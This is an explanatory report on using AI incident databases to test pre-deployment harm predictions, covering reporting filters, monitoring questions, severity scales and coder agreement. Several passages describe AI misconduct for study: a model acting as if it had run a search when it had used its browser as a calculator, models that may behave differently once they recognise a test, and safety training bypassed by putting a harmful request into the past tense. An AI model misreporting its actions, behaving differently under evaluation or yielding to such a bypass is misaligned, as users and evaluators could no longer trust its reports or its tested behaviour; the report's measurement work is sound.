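# Using recorded incidents to estimate the harm done by deployed AI systems

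## What incidents can tell us that tests before release cannot

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system plays a part in actual harm, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian or a fraudster using a cloned voice to empty someone's bank account. Journalists, regulators, companies and volunteers have recorded such events for some years, mostly to help engineers avoid repeating them. The records also let an evaluator compare what a developer expected before releasing a system with what happened to people afterwards.

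Those expectations are pre-deployment predictions, a term that covers any estimate of harm made before release. The estimate can come from a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule), red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), a risk model or an expert's judgement. Many of these predictions are in words, such as "low risk of misuse", and it is hard to say afterwards whether such a prediction was right.

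### Why a prediction leaves so much open

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between how AI models perform in tests and how they perform in the world. Part of the gap comes from the tests themselves, which may not measure what their names suggest. Researchers call this a problem of *construct validity*, which is how far a score is evidence about what the tester wanted to know.

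Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. If two benchmarks both measure bias, they ought to put the models in roughly the same order. For safety benchmarks this often failed. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely used bias test, ranked the models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. The test items suggest why. One of them tells the model that Maria and John often go to the gym together, asks who is strong, and counts "not answerable" as correct. A model that picks John may be sexist, or it may just be bad at noticing missing information. (Weak agreement does not prove that the tests are bad. As Desai and colleagues point out, a safety concept may really be several things under one name. But in that case a single score is a poor guide to any one harm.)

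Even a test that measures the right thing may not resemble real use. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) defines *ecological validity* as the extent to which results carry over to settings outside the test. There is little reason to expect high ecological validity from language-model benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 of them from leading conferences and found that fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest have little basis for judging whether a difference between two models is noise.

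OpenAI has tried to make tests before release more like real use by building them from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took chats that users had held with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. They counted how often the replies fell into each of 20 categories of misbehaviour, then repeated the count on real traffic after release. They also asked a model to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, against about 5% of real ones. The simulated chats were much harder to tell from real use, which matters because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in it.

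The forecasts were informative but rough, generally falling within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search in 35.2 cases per 100,000, and the forecast was 1.7. On average, the method was no better than assuming that a new model would misbehave as often as the previous one, although it did better in most of the categories where the rate changed a lot. The forecasts also cover only what the model writes, and whether a bad reply hurts anyone depends on who reads it and what they do next.

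The size of the harm also depends on how many people will use a system and what they will use it for, which nobody knows at release. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 140 million in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. Even if someone had predicted its harm per user exactly right in January 2024, and that rate had stayed constant, the number of people harmed each week would have grown about sixfold. The kind of use changed too. One survey cited in the paper found that 32% of US adults had used chatbots for health information by the end of 2025, twice as many as in 2024.

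People also change what they do once they can use a system. Some look for ways around its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers who got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense. Other companies adapt the model for their own products and can weaken its safety features without meaning to, as *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) notes. The paper distinguishes *known unknowns*, such as how a model will behave in a sensitive setting that everyone can foresee, from *unknown unknowns*, such as a use that nobody foresaw. More testing helps with known unknowns, but it is much less clear how to write a test for unknown unknowns.

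Some failures are too rare for any affordable test to find reliably. Williams and colleagues describe a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has roughly a one in ten chance of including one. A service with 100 million conversations a day, to take a round number, would produce ten a day on average.

Incidents come from real use, so they reflect the actual users, their workarounds and the full scale of deployment. But incident records are incomplete, and most of the work of estimating harm from them is accounting for what is missing.

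### The terms

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an *incident* as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. It defines a *hazard* as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

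A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the example of a robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. If the robot instead detects the fault and shuts itself down, the event usually does not count, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. The database's "incidents" include near misses as well as actual harm, so its totals measure something slightly different from the number of incidents as defined here. Laws that require reporting usually cover only a narrower class, the *serious incident*, which each law defines differently.

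The overall harm has a *scope*, meaning which kinds of harm occur, to whom and where, and a *scale*, meaning how many people or cases it affects and how severely. A prediction can be right about one and wrong about the other. For example, someone might correctly predict that a chatbot will give bad medical advice but badly misjudge how often.

*Exposure* is the number of opportunities for the harm to occur. The natural unit for a self-driving car is miles driven. For a chatbot, it might be conversations, users, or only conversations in which someone mentions a symptom. The *harm rate* is harm per unit of exposure. *Reporting probability* is the chance that a harm of a given kind appears in the record the evaluator uses.

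### One equation with three unknowns

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, and Mengesha and colleagues make the same complaint about raw incident counts, namely that they mix up how much people use a system, how harmful each use is, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. Written as a formula:

**expected number of recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability**

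Take an invented chatbot with 10 million conversations a month. It causes 20 harms per million conversations, which makes 200 harms, and 5% of them reach a public database. The evaluator should expect 10 records. Some months later there are 20. Any of the following would produce that:

| What happened | Conversations a month | Harms per million | Reporting probability | Actual harms | Expected records |
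|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 million | 20 | 5% | 200 | 10 |
| Use doubled | 20 million | 20 | 5% | 400 | 20 |
| The system became more harmful | 10 million | 40 | 5% | 400 | 20 |
| The press took an interest | 10 million | 20 | 10% | 200 | 20 |
| Use quadrupled, and the system became safer | 40 million | 10 | 5% | 400 | 20 |

Suppose the developer had predicted 20 harms per million. That prediction is still right if use doubled or the press took an interest. It is half the true rate if the system became more harmful, and double the true rate in the last row. The 20 records look the same in every case, so the evaluator cannot tell from them which row is true. The evaluator needs outside information on at least two of the factors to work out the remaining one.

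The last row describes a realistic case. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations US users had with chatbots while seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The total number of these conversations tripled from about 4 million in 2024 to about 12 million in 2025, while the number of harmful ones rose from about 2.4 million to about 4 million, so the harm rate fell from about 60% to about 33%. The exact values are unreliable because they come from extrapolating OpenAI's published figures to other companies' chatbots. But someone who saw only the rising number of harmful conversations would have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous per use, when these estimates suggest the opposite.

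The formula gives an expected value, and real counts vary around it. All its terms have to refer to the same harm, unit of exposure and period. It also assumes that every record is a genuine case and appears only once, but databases contain duplicates and events in which the AI system's role is doubtful. Because the formula counts events, it gives a record of one injury the same weight as a record covering hundreds of victims unless the evaluator corrects for that.

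The probability that a harm is reported varies greatly between kinds of harm. Fatal crashes make the news, but a person's gradual dependence on a chatbot usually doesn't. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 recorded incidents involving children, warns that such gradual harms are probably under-counted for this reason. Using the same reporting probability for both would make crashes look more common than dependence even if they weren't.

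The chance that a harm goes unrecorded also matters when the record is empty. If the invented chatbot had caused ten harms and each had a 5% chance of reaching the database, there would be about a 60% chance that the database contained none of them. For this reason, Abraham and colleagues call the earliest phase in their scheme "No Evidenced Occurrence" and insist that it means only an absence of evidence.

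### Where the approach comes from

Most of this is modelled on aviation. In 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain after its crew misunderstood air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, according to a NASA presentation (2017), a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United's pilots had told the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, but there was no way to pass the warning on to other airlines. The regulator then asked NASA, which had no enforcement role, to run a reporting system. It opened on April 15, 1976, and NASA's *CALLBACK* gives its founding principles as voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent. According to Gailmard and colleagues, the US government has also collected reports of adverse events from drugs and medical devices for decades, and the early mandatory schemes followed public health crises.

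Several groups began collecting AI incidents from 2018 on, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) recounts. The best known collection is the AI Incident Database. McGregor introduced it in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), arguing that companies kept repeating one another's mistakes because the industry had no collective memory. The database then held more than 1,000 reports. By October 2025, Abraham and colleagues counted 5,300, covering only 1,200 incidents because many events attract more than one article.

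AI incident databases copied only part of aviation's approach. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* holds up air travel as the example to follow and cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. Airlines know how far they fly, and expert investigators examine their accidents. The AI databases work mainly from news reports, so they have no equivalent of the mileage or the investigators. These gaps make it hard to estimate a rate, though they matter little for the databases' original purpose of showing engineers what can go wrong, since one well-described case is enough for a lesson. The 2026 papers by Abraham and Mengesha and their colleagues therefore turn to epidemiology, because public health agencies have long had to estimate how common a disease is from incomplete reports about a population of uncertain size.

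### The order of work

An evaluator who wants to test a prediction against incidents has to supply what the archive lacks. The work goes roughly in this order:

1. Decide what to count, by writing a *monitoring question*: a precise statement of who is at risk, through what exposure, of which countable harm, over what period.
2. Search the public databases and other open records for matching cases.
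3. Seek out the cases that never reach the press, from developers, users and victims.
4. Judge, case by case, whether the AI system caused or contributed to the harm, and which system and whose decision did so. This judgement is *attribution*.
5. Estimate how many harms the records missed, how many people they affected and how badly.
6. Compare the total with exposure to get a harm rate.
7. Update the pre-deployment prediction, by more or less depending on how good the evidence is.
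8. Where the prediction was wrong, go back to the tests and find out what they missed.

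## Deciding what to count

Before an evaluator can use incidents to test the claim that chatbots endanger teenagers, somebody has to specify which teenagers, doing what, would suffer which harm, and how often. Otherwise, people can support the claim by citing a suicide or dispute it by citing the millions of teenagers who use chatbots and come to no harm. A developer's prediction of "low risk to minors" needs the same details.

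### The SORT form

Mengesha and colleagues offer a template for such monitoring questions, adapted from one that doctors use to frame clinical questions. It has four parts: the *subject* (who or what is at risk), the *opportunity* (what exposes them to the harm), the *risk event* (the harm to count) and the *timeframe*. Together they make a sentence:

**Among [subjects] that [have an opportunity for harm], how many [risk events] per [period]?**

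The first two parts define the exposure and the third defines the harm. Subjects can be people, conversations, vehicles or deployments of a system.

In the claim about teenagers, "teenagers" might mean everyone aged 13 to 19 or only minors. "Chatbots" might include homework helpers, or only *AI companions*, which are systems designed for conversations that feel personal. "Endanger" could cover anything from a bad reply to a death. One way to settle all this is to ask:

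*Among residents aged 13 to 17 who regularly use an AI companion, how many receive hospital treatment for self-harm that the companion encouraged, per calendar year?*

The table applies this question to an invented country with one million 13- to 17-year-olds, then changes one part of the question at a time. The shares using companions are based on a US survey that Mengesha and colleagues cite, in which 52% of teenagers used them regularly and 12% used them for emotional support. All the other numbers are made up.

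| Version of the question | Cases in a year | Group exposed | Cases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 60 | 520,000 | 11.5 |
| Opportunity: living in the country, with or without a companion | 60 | 1,000,000 | 6 |
| Opportunity: using a companion for emotional support | 48 | 120,000 | 40 |
| Subject: ages 13 to 19 | 90 | 700,000 | 12.9 |
| Risk event: death | 2 | 520,000 | 0.4 |
| Risk event: a conversation in which the companion encourages self-harm | 6,000 | 520,000 | 1,154 |

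Every row describes the same country, yet the answer ranges from 0.4 to 1,154. None of these answers is wrong, and the choice among them should depend first on the prediction being tested. If the developer predicted how often its chatbot would give a harmful reply, the matching risk event is a harmful reply. Testing that prediction against hospital treatments also requires assuming how many of those replies lead to an injury (one in 100 in this country).

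Public databases rarely include individual replies, so the risk event that matches the prediction often differs from the one recorded. When it does, it seems best to write a question for each event and state the assumption that links them.

The length of the counting period also matters. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT's default model gave undesired replies in about 60% of conversations about self-harm until July 2025, and in about 8% from October. Annual counts would average over that change. Quarterly counts would show it, but each would include fewer cases.

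A question can also be too narrow. If the subject is teenagers and the risk event is a death by suicide that a language model assisted, Mengesha and colleagues expect few full matches and many *partial matches*, such as adults who died or teenagers who survived. A high ratio of partial to full matches suggests that the evaluator should broaden the question. An evaluator who includes the adults must also add adult users to the exposure, or the rate will be too high.

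Their software uses "partial match" slightly differently. A language model reads each incident and marks the subject and the risk event as true, false or indeterminate, and an incident with an indeterminate mark is a partial match. An incident whose victim is plainly an adult is therefore not a match, while one that doesn't state the victim's age is a partial match. These two groups are worth keeping apart because incidents with missing details might belong in the count, so they help to set an upper limit on it. Incidents with adult victims don't belong in it unless the question changes.

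### One incident or many

Some incidents have no clear beginning or end. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) points out that it is unclear when the algorithm entered the process. It is also unclear when the harm stopped, since many of the children went into foster care. The database has one entry for the whole affair, but it could equally have one for each family. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still lists both the boundaries of an incident and the counting of repeated failures as unsolved.

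Databases use working rules to date incidents. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the date of the harmful event or, for an ongoing episode, the date of the first harm. A later lawsuit or recall belongs to the same incident, and editors use its date only when they lack a date for the harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which compared incidents with companies' securities filings, had a starting date for 1,036 of its 1,901 incidents. For the other 865, it used the date under which the database listed the case. Annual counts based on such dates may put some incidents in the wrong year.

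Repeated failures are harder to count. The AI Incident Database classifies a separate event as a *variant* if it involves the same system and similar causes and harms. But Paeth and colleagues note that reports of several crashes often lack the technical details needed to tell them apart. For a coordinated campaign, such as a series of deepfakes, Atherton and McGregor allow one record for the campaign and another for a notable event within it. This helps people browsing the archive, but an evaluator who adds up the records will count the event twice.

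Allmendinger and colleagues merged records from three databases. They grouped records with similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other, then had a language model decide which described the same incident. They instructed the model to keep records separate when in doubt, because a wrong merge erases an incident, while a missed one leaves a duplicate. This rule is sensible for an archive, but it raises the total. An evaluator estimating a rate could give two totals, one with the doubtful records merged and one with them kept separate.

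Records also differ enormously in how many people they cover. For their question about chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues found 12 matching incidents from 2025 in the AI Incident Database:

- six were individual cases;
- three were reports of safety tests;
- three were composite reports about many people or chatbots at once.

Their software estimated that these 12 incidents involved between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, nearly all of them from two of the composite reports. The OECD's monitor returned 77 matches for the same year, but only three individual cases remained after they removed composites and duplicates. They had also estimated about 4 million harmful conversations from usage data. The answer for 2025 could therefore be 3, 12, 77 or 4 million, depending on whether one counts cases, records or conversations. The evaluator has to choose one unit and use it throughout.

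### Harms that build up slowly

A teenager's growing dependence on an AI companion doesn't happen on a particular date, and neither does harm to a whole society. Paeth and colleagues give the example of YouTube's recommendation system, which reportedly showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the result, though it is not obvious that any one viewer was harmed. Atherton and McGregor keep purely statistical findings out of the incident list unless a source identifies particular events, so most searches of the archive for slow harms will find nothing.

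One way round this is to count people in a given state. For dependence, we could count the regular users aged 13 to 17 who score above a fixed cut-off on a dependence questionnaire at the end of the year. Epidemiologists call this *prevalence*, as opposed to *incidence*, the number of new cases over a period. The count has to come from a survey, and Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and company data for harms that are too common, diffuse or private for incident reports. But a rise in prevalence is ambiguous, because it can mean that more people are becoming dependent or that fewer are recovering.

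### Grading severity

Counting incidents gives a bruise and a death equal weight unless the evaluator also grades severity. The MIT AI Incident Tracker has the most developed severity scale for AI incidents, and uses language models to classify and grade the entries in the AI Incident Database. The scale, described in MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, has 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic.

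The original ten categories are physical harm, disrupted infrastructure, damaged property, financial loss, harm to the environment, toxic or malicious content, unequal treatment of different groups, violations of human or civil rights, harm to democratic norms, and loss of privacy. They come from *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, a framework from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The framework left severity for later versions. MIT has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

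MIT FutureTech, the research group that publishes the tracker, spelled out the levels of the original ten categories for a survey of experts. Three of them run as follows:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people |
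| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people affected |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

The labels can mislead. A teenager who survives self-harm with permanent injuries falls under "Minor" for physical harm, and one death gets the same level as 99 deaths. This version has no level for a loss of $50 billion, but a presentation on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, closes the gap by extending level 4 to $100 billion. "Negligible" also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. Because one incident can appear in several categories, adding up the categories can count it more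 than once.

The levels rank incidents by severity but don't measure how much worse one level is than another, so averaging them can mislead. Suppose one incident costs $100,000 (level 2) and another costs $1 billion (level 4). The average level is 3, which suggests a loss of at most $100 million, but the real average is about $500 million. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), an analysis of the tracker's data, treats the ratings as purely ordinal for this purpose. Comparing levels across categories is also unsafe. Mylius, who built the original tool, does not claim in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) that a level 3 for privacy is as bad as a level 3 for physical harm. An evaluator can avoid both problems by reporting the number of incidents at each level in each category.

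### Would someone else get the same count?

Both the count and the grades depend on people or models reading reports and making judgements. The usual measure of agreement between two coders is *Cohen's kappa*, which allows for the fact that they would sometimes agree by luck:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Cohen's kappa equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two coders read the same 100 records and each mark 10 as matches, but only five of those records are marked by both. They agree on those five and on 85 non-matches, so their raw agreement is 90%. Chance alone would give 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so kappa is only 0.44.

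Severity seems to be especially hard to agree on. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently graded ten incidents, a very small sample. Their kappa for severity, weighted to penalise large disagreements more, was 0.31, which is conventionally labelled "fair". Several language models scored at least as high, but MIT compared them with the labels the reviewers agreed on after discussion, which is probably an easier test than matching another person's first judgement.

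When Mylius spot-checked an earlier version of the tool, its severity rating differed from a human's by one or two levels in roughly 20% of incidents. Each financial-loss boundary is 100 times the one below it, so a one-level error can be very large in dollars. Disagreement was more common in categories defined by wording than in those defined by numbers, which is a reason to prefer an observable risk event where there is a choice.

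Coders do better at identifying the kind of harm and who was involved. Allmendinger and colleagues wrote their coding rules in advance and required the model to support every label with a quotation. The model's kappa with a human coder was 0.92 on 100 incidents. Mengesha and colleagues had a model and humans decide whether each incident matched a monitoring question, yes or no. The average kappa between model and humans was 0.81 on chatbots and 0.69 on self-driving cars, higher than the humans' agreement with one another (0.68 and 0.56). But the model did much worse than the humans (0.51 against 0.80) at judging whether the risk event itself had occurred in the self-driving cases. These figures are a rough check because each question had only three or four human raters.

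Paeth and colleagues conclude from years of editing that better definitions and examples reduce the variation between coders but do not remove it. A practical response is to find the doubtful cases and have people read them. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) uses three language models to label each of 6,639 incidents separately and treats the incidents they disagree on as ambiguous. Comparing the labels won't catch errors that all three models share, so people should also check a sample of the cases where the models agree.

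### Writing down the test first

Once the question is fixed, and before looking at the cases, the evaluator should write down what the prediction implies for the count and which results would raise or lower the estimate.

Suppose the developer of the invented country's companions had predicted five hospital treatments a year per 100,000 regular users aged 13 to 17. With 520,000 users, that makes 26 treatments a year. If the evaluator thinks that 20% of such cases reach the databases, the prediction implies about five records. Even if the predicted rate and the 20% are both right, chance alone would produce ten or more records about 4% of the time, and one or none about 3% of the time. The evaluator could reasonably raise the estimate if there are ten or more records, lower it if there is one or none, and otherwise leave it roughly unchanged.

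The plan also has to include the reporting probability. If it were 40%, the same prediction would imply about ten records, so finding ten would not be surprising. An evaluator who chooses the probability after seeing the records can explain away almost any result.

Choosing the question after seeing the incidents is worse, because the incident that prompted the question is certain to match it. For example, the widely reported death of a 16-year-old who used an AI companion might lead an evaluator to ask about minors, companions and suicide. That death is a good reason to ask the question but weak evidence about the answer, so the evaluator should leave it out and count cases from a later period.

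Trying many versions of the same question causes a similar problem. If 20 independent versions each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The versions overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

This is hard to reconcile with the advice to loosen a question that yields too many partial matches, since the evaluator has to see some cases to know whether it does. The evaluator can solve this by adjusting the question on one year's incidents, then applying it unchanged to the next year's.

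When several definitions are defensible, the evaluator can commit to reporting results under all of them. Allmendinger and colleagues measured the share of incidents involving a type of risk that the company had not disclosed to investors either before or after the incident. The share was 50% when they divided risks into 24 types, 42% with seven broader types, and 26% when disclosing any AI harm was enough.

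## Finding incidents in public records

Once the question is written down, the evaluator can start looking for cases in the public databases, which are free to search and hold thousands of entries. The number of entries that match the question depends a good deal on how each database gets its material.

### How the main databases work

The AI Incident Database relies on contributors to submit sources, usually news articles. An editor decides whether each source describes a new incident or one already in the database. Mengesha and colleagues report that the database had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some use keyword alerts or search for cases.

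The contents of the AI Incident Database depend on what a fairly small group of people reads, and when. In September 2026 the database gained an entry, based on a news report from October 2022, about a police lieutenant in Kansas who used a licence-plate reader to monitor his estranged wife. A similar case from California was added three days later, so somebody may have been searching for that kind of misuse. An evaluator who counted incidents by date of entry would put the Kansas case in the wrong year. Counting by date of harm avoids this but undercounts the most recent months, because some reports of those incidents have yet to appear. For self-driving incidents, Abraham and colleagues found that the average report came 170 days after the event.

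The database is still small. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, counted 1,597 incidents in a copy from July 27, 2026, and by late September the newest entry was number 1697. (The numbering is only a rough guide to size, since editors retire a number when they merge two entries.)

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* finds incidents in news articles and takes no submissions. According to the OECD, a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into an "event". Language models then label each AI-related event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated, and check the label against the individual articles. On December 2, 2026, the monitor listed about 19,500 incidents and hazards, more than 11 times as many entries as the AI Incident Database.

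Much of that difference comes from what each counts. Mengesha and colleagues found that 5,312 of the monitor's 14,530 entries in spring 2026 were hazards. The monitor's hazards include a former OpenAI researcher's warning that advanced AI could cause asset prices to collapse, and a plan to launch a data centre into orbit.

The monitor also splits single events into several. It adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. Suppose a chatbot user dies in March, the family sues in June and the company settles the following January. The monitor could easily record this as three events, while the AI Incident Database should have one entry with several articles attached.

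Sometimes the monitor makes the opposite mistake and labels an experiment as an incident. One entry from December 1, 2026 combines real cyberattacks on the Canadian government with a British experiment in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network, and the monitor labels the whole entry an incident. The Canadian attacks also appear to have their own entry that day.

In November 2024, the OECD switched from older machine-learning techniques to language models, and it is still reprocessing the earlier entries. Until it finishes, differences between years before and after the switch will partly reflect the change of method.

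The third well-known collection is AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). Paeth and colleagues describe it as indexing similar public reports by a different method. Its name suggests a wider scope, which could include controversies that involved no harm and automated systems that don't use AI. An evaluator should check that each entry fits the monitoring question before counting it.

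It makes sense to search more than one collection and merge the results. Anyone can download the whole AI Incident Database, but the OECD's monitor exports at most 100 results at a time, so Mengesha and colleagues ran searches over short periods and joined the files. The evaluator should record the date of each copy, because editors keep adding, merging and correcting entries. A listing in a second database does not by itself make a case better confirmed, because the databases draw largely on the same news and both entries may rest on one article.

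### Six filters between a harm and a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a public database. A recent entry illustrates them. An Australian patient agreed to let an AI system take notes at her first appointment with a urologist, and the notes falsely said that she used psychedelic mushrooms. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported the story, and it became incident 1695 in the AI Incident Database.

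Suppose AI note-takers made 10,000 errors like this in a year. The shares in the table are invented, and each applies only to the cases that passed the filter above it.

| Filter | What has to happen | Share that passes | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone reads the note and spots the error | 1 in 5 | 2,000 |
| Attribution | That person realises that an AI system wrote it | 1 in 2 | 1,000 |
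| Recording | Some account of the error survives after the clinic corrects the note | 1 in 2 | 500 |
| Disclosure | The account reaches someone who reports it, such as a journalist | 1 in 50 | 10 |
| Capture | A database picks up the report | 2 in 5 | 4 |
| Scope | The case fits the database's definition of an incident | 1 in 2 | 2 |

Two of the 10,000 errors end up in the database, a reporting probability of 0.02%. This probability is the product of the six shares, so a change in any one of them changes the number of records by the same proportion. If clinics labeled every AI-written note, and all the patients who spotted an error then knew it came from the AI, the number of records would double to four even though the number of errors stayed the same.

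A fatal robotaxi crash is much more likely to be recorded. Police attend, the vehicle is obviously self-driving, and a regulator investigates. If each filter let 95% of such deaths through, about 74% would be on record. Comparing the raw counts of the two harms would then overstate the deaths, relative to the false notes, more than 3,000-fold.

It can take years to link an incident to an AI system. In October 2024 a man stabbed three five-year-old boys in Zürich. The AI Incident Database added the case in September 2026, with a news report on the indictment, according to which the attacker had used ChatGPT in his planning. Anyone searching for such cases in 2025 would have missed it. If police had not examined how he prepared, the attack might never have been counted as an AI incident.

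Disclosure often depends on people who have reasons to keep quiet. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) points out that companies understand their own failures best, but that a written record of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit against them. McGregor started the database in 2018 and says companies and governments have not shared incidents in the way he hoped they would.

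Databases differ in what they count as an incident. Atherton and McGregor tell editors that a chatbot's wrong answer is usually not an incident if nobody relied on it. By the same logic, an editor might reject a report of a false medical note that a doctor deleted the next day. An evaluator studying errors rather than their consequences should therefore expect few matches, even if the errors are common.

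Mengesha and colleagues sort harms by how likely they are to get through all six filters:

- **Likely:** sudden, dramatic and plainly AI-related harm to an individual who speaks English and has the means to complain. Their examples are a chatbot's shocking reply that goes viral and a fatal crash that a regulator investigates.
- **Moderately likely:** harm that leaves a record but is hard to attribute or slow to come out, such as a biased algorithm that surfaces through a lawsuit.
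- **Unlikely:** slow or diffuse harm to people with little power. They describe a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. Nobody can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and eventually the lender replaces the model.

This ranking is the researchers' judgement, and nobody has measured the probabilities. The bias towards English may also be weaker in the OECD's monitor, whose entries for December 1, 2026 include cases from Egypt, South Korea and Bangladesh. But the third group is a problem for anyone testing a prediction, because the databases would look much the same whether such harm was rare or widespread.

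### What the editors find ambiguous

Even after a case is received, it may not be clear what to record. The date may be unclear, the failure may be repeated, or the harm may be to society at large. Paeth and colleagues add that facts may be missing.

Repeated acts are especially hard to separate in disinformation campaigns. One entry in the database covers a single deepfake aimed at Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. Another covers Russia's use of AI to weaken Western support for Ukraine, which must include many separate acts. The editors would often prefer separate entries, but journalists tend to write about the whole campaign and leave out the details needed to tell events apart. The number of entries therefore depends partly on how journalists report a campaign.

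Entries about harm to society often don't identify an injured person, so an evaluator who is counting victims has to leave these entries out or handle them separately.

Some missing facts are out of the editors' reach, such as which model a company was running, and others are lost because the operator kept no logs or somebody destroyed them. Paeth and colleagues conclude that even compulsory reporting would leave gaps. Because of these gaps, one of the classification schemes used with the database marks each technical finding as "known" or "potential", which lets a later reader upgrade or discard it.

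The database's editors do not investigate incidents. Atherton and McGregor describe the database as a record of publicly documented allegations. An entry based on a new lawsuit shows only that someone made a claim, which may later fail.

### A test against compulsory reports

The best evidence on how well a database built from news tracks actual events comes from California, which requires every company testing self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, month by month, from January 2019 to February 2025. If the press covered a steady share of collisions, the two series would rise and fall together, and the database could be used where no official figures exist.

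The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none. Because articles can lag behind collisions, Abraham and colleagues also shifted one series against the other by up to six months in each direction. The best correlation they found was 0.199, with the database two months behind, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

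They then classified each month into one of six phases of risk, such as "Rapid Expansion" or "Endemic and Mitigated", once using each series. The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.062, barely better than chance. An algorithm for detecting lasting shifts found three in the database and five in the state's reports, and only two coincided.

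The clearest example is Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In October 2023 one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise suspended operations, and its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Yet self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database were slightly more frequent in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to a burst of press coverage. The rise was well within what chance could produce, but the database showed no drop in incidents after a large fleet stopped operating.

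The two series differ partly because they cover different things. The database series includes incidents from other states and from Tesla's driver-assistance software, which needs a human supervisor. One of its entries is not a crash but a set of allegations that Tesla misrepresented that software. The paper's dates also don't match its count of months, so its exact figures deserve some caution.

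The test is also hard to pass, even for a fair sample, because the database never had more than four incidents in a month, and the noise in such small counts lowers the correlation. Suppose that collisions averaged ten a month, roughly the rate in the study's 793 state reports, with a standard deviation of five, and that every collision had the same 8% chance of reaching the database. The database would then be a fair sample, yet the expected correlation would be only about 0.4. The comparison of phases has a similar problem. More than half the months had no incident in the database, and the scheme gives those months a label that the state's series never received, so the two series could not agree in those months.

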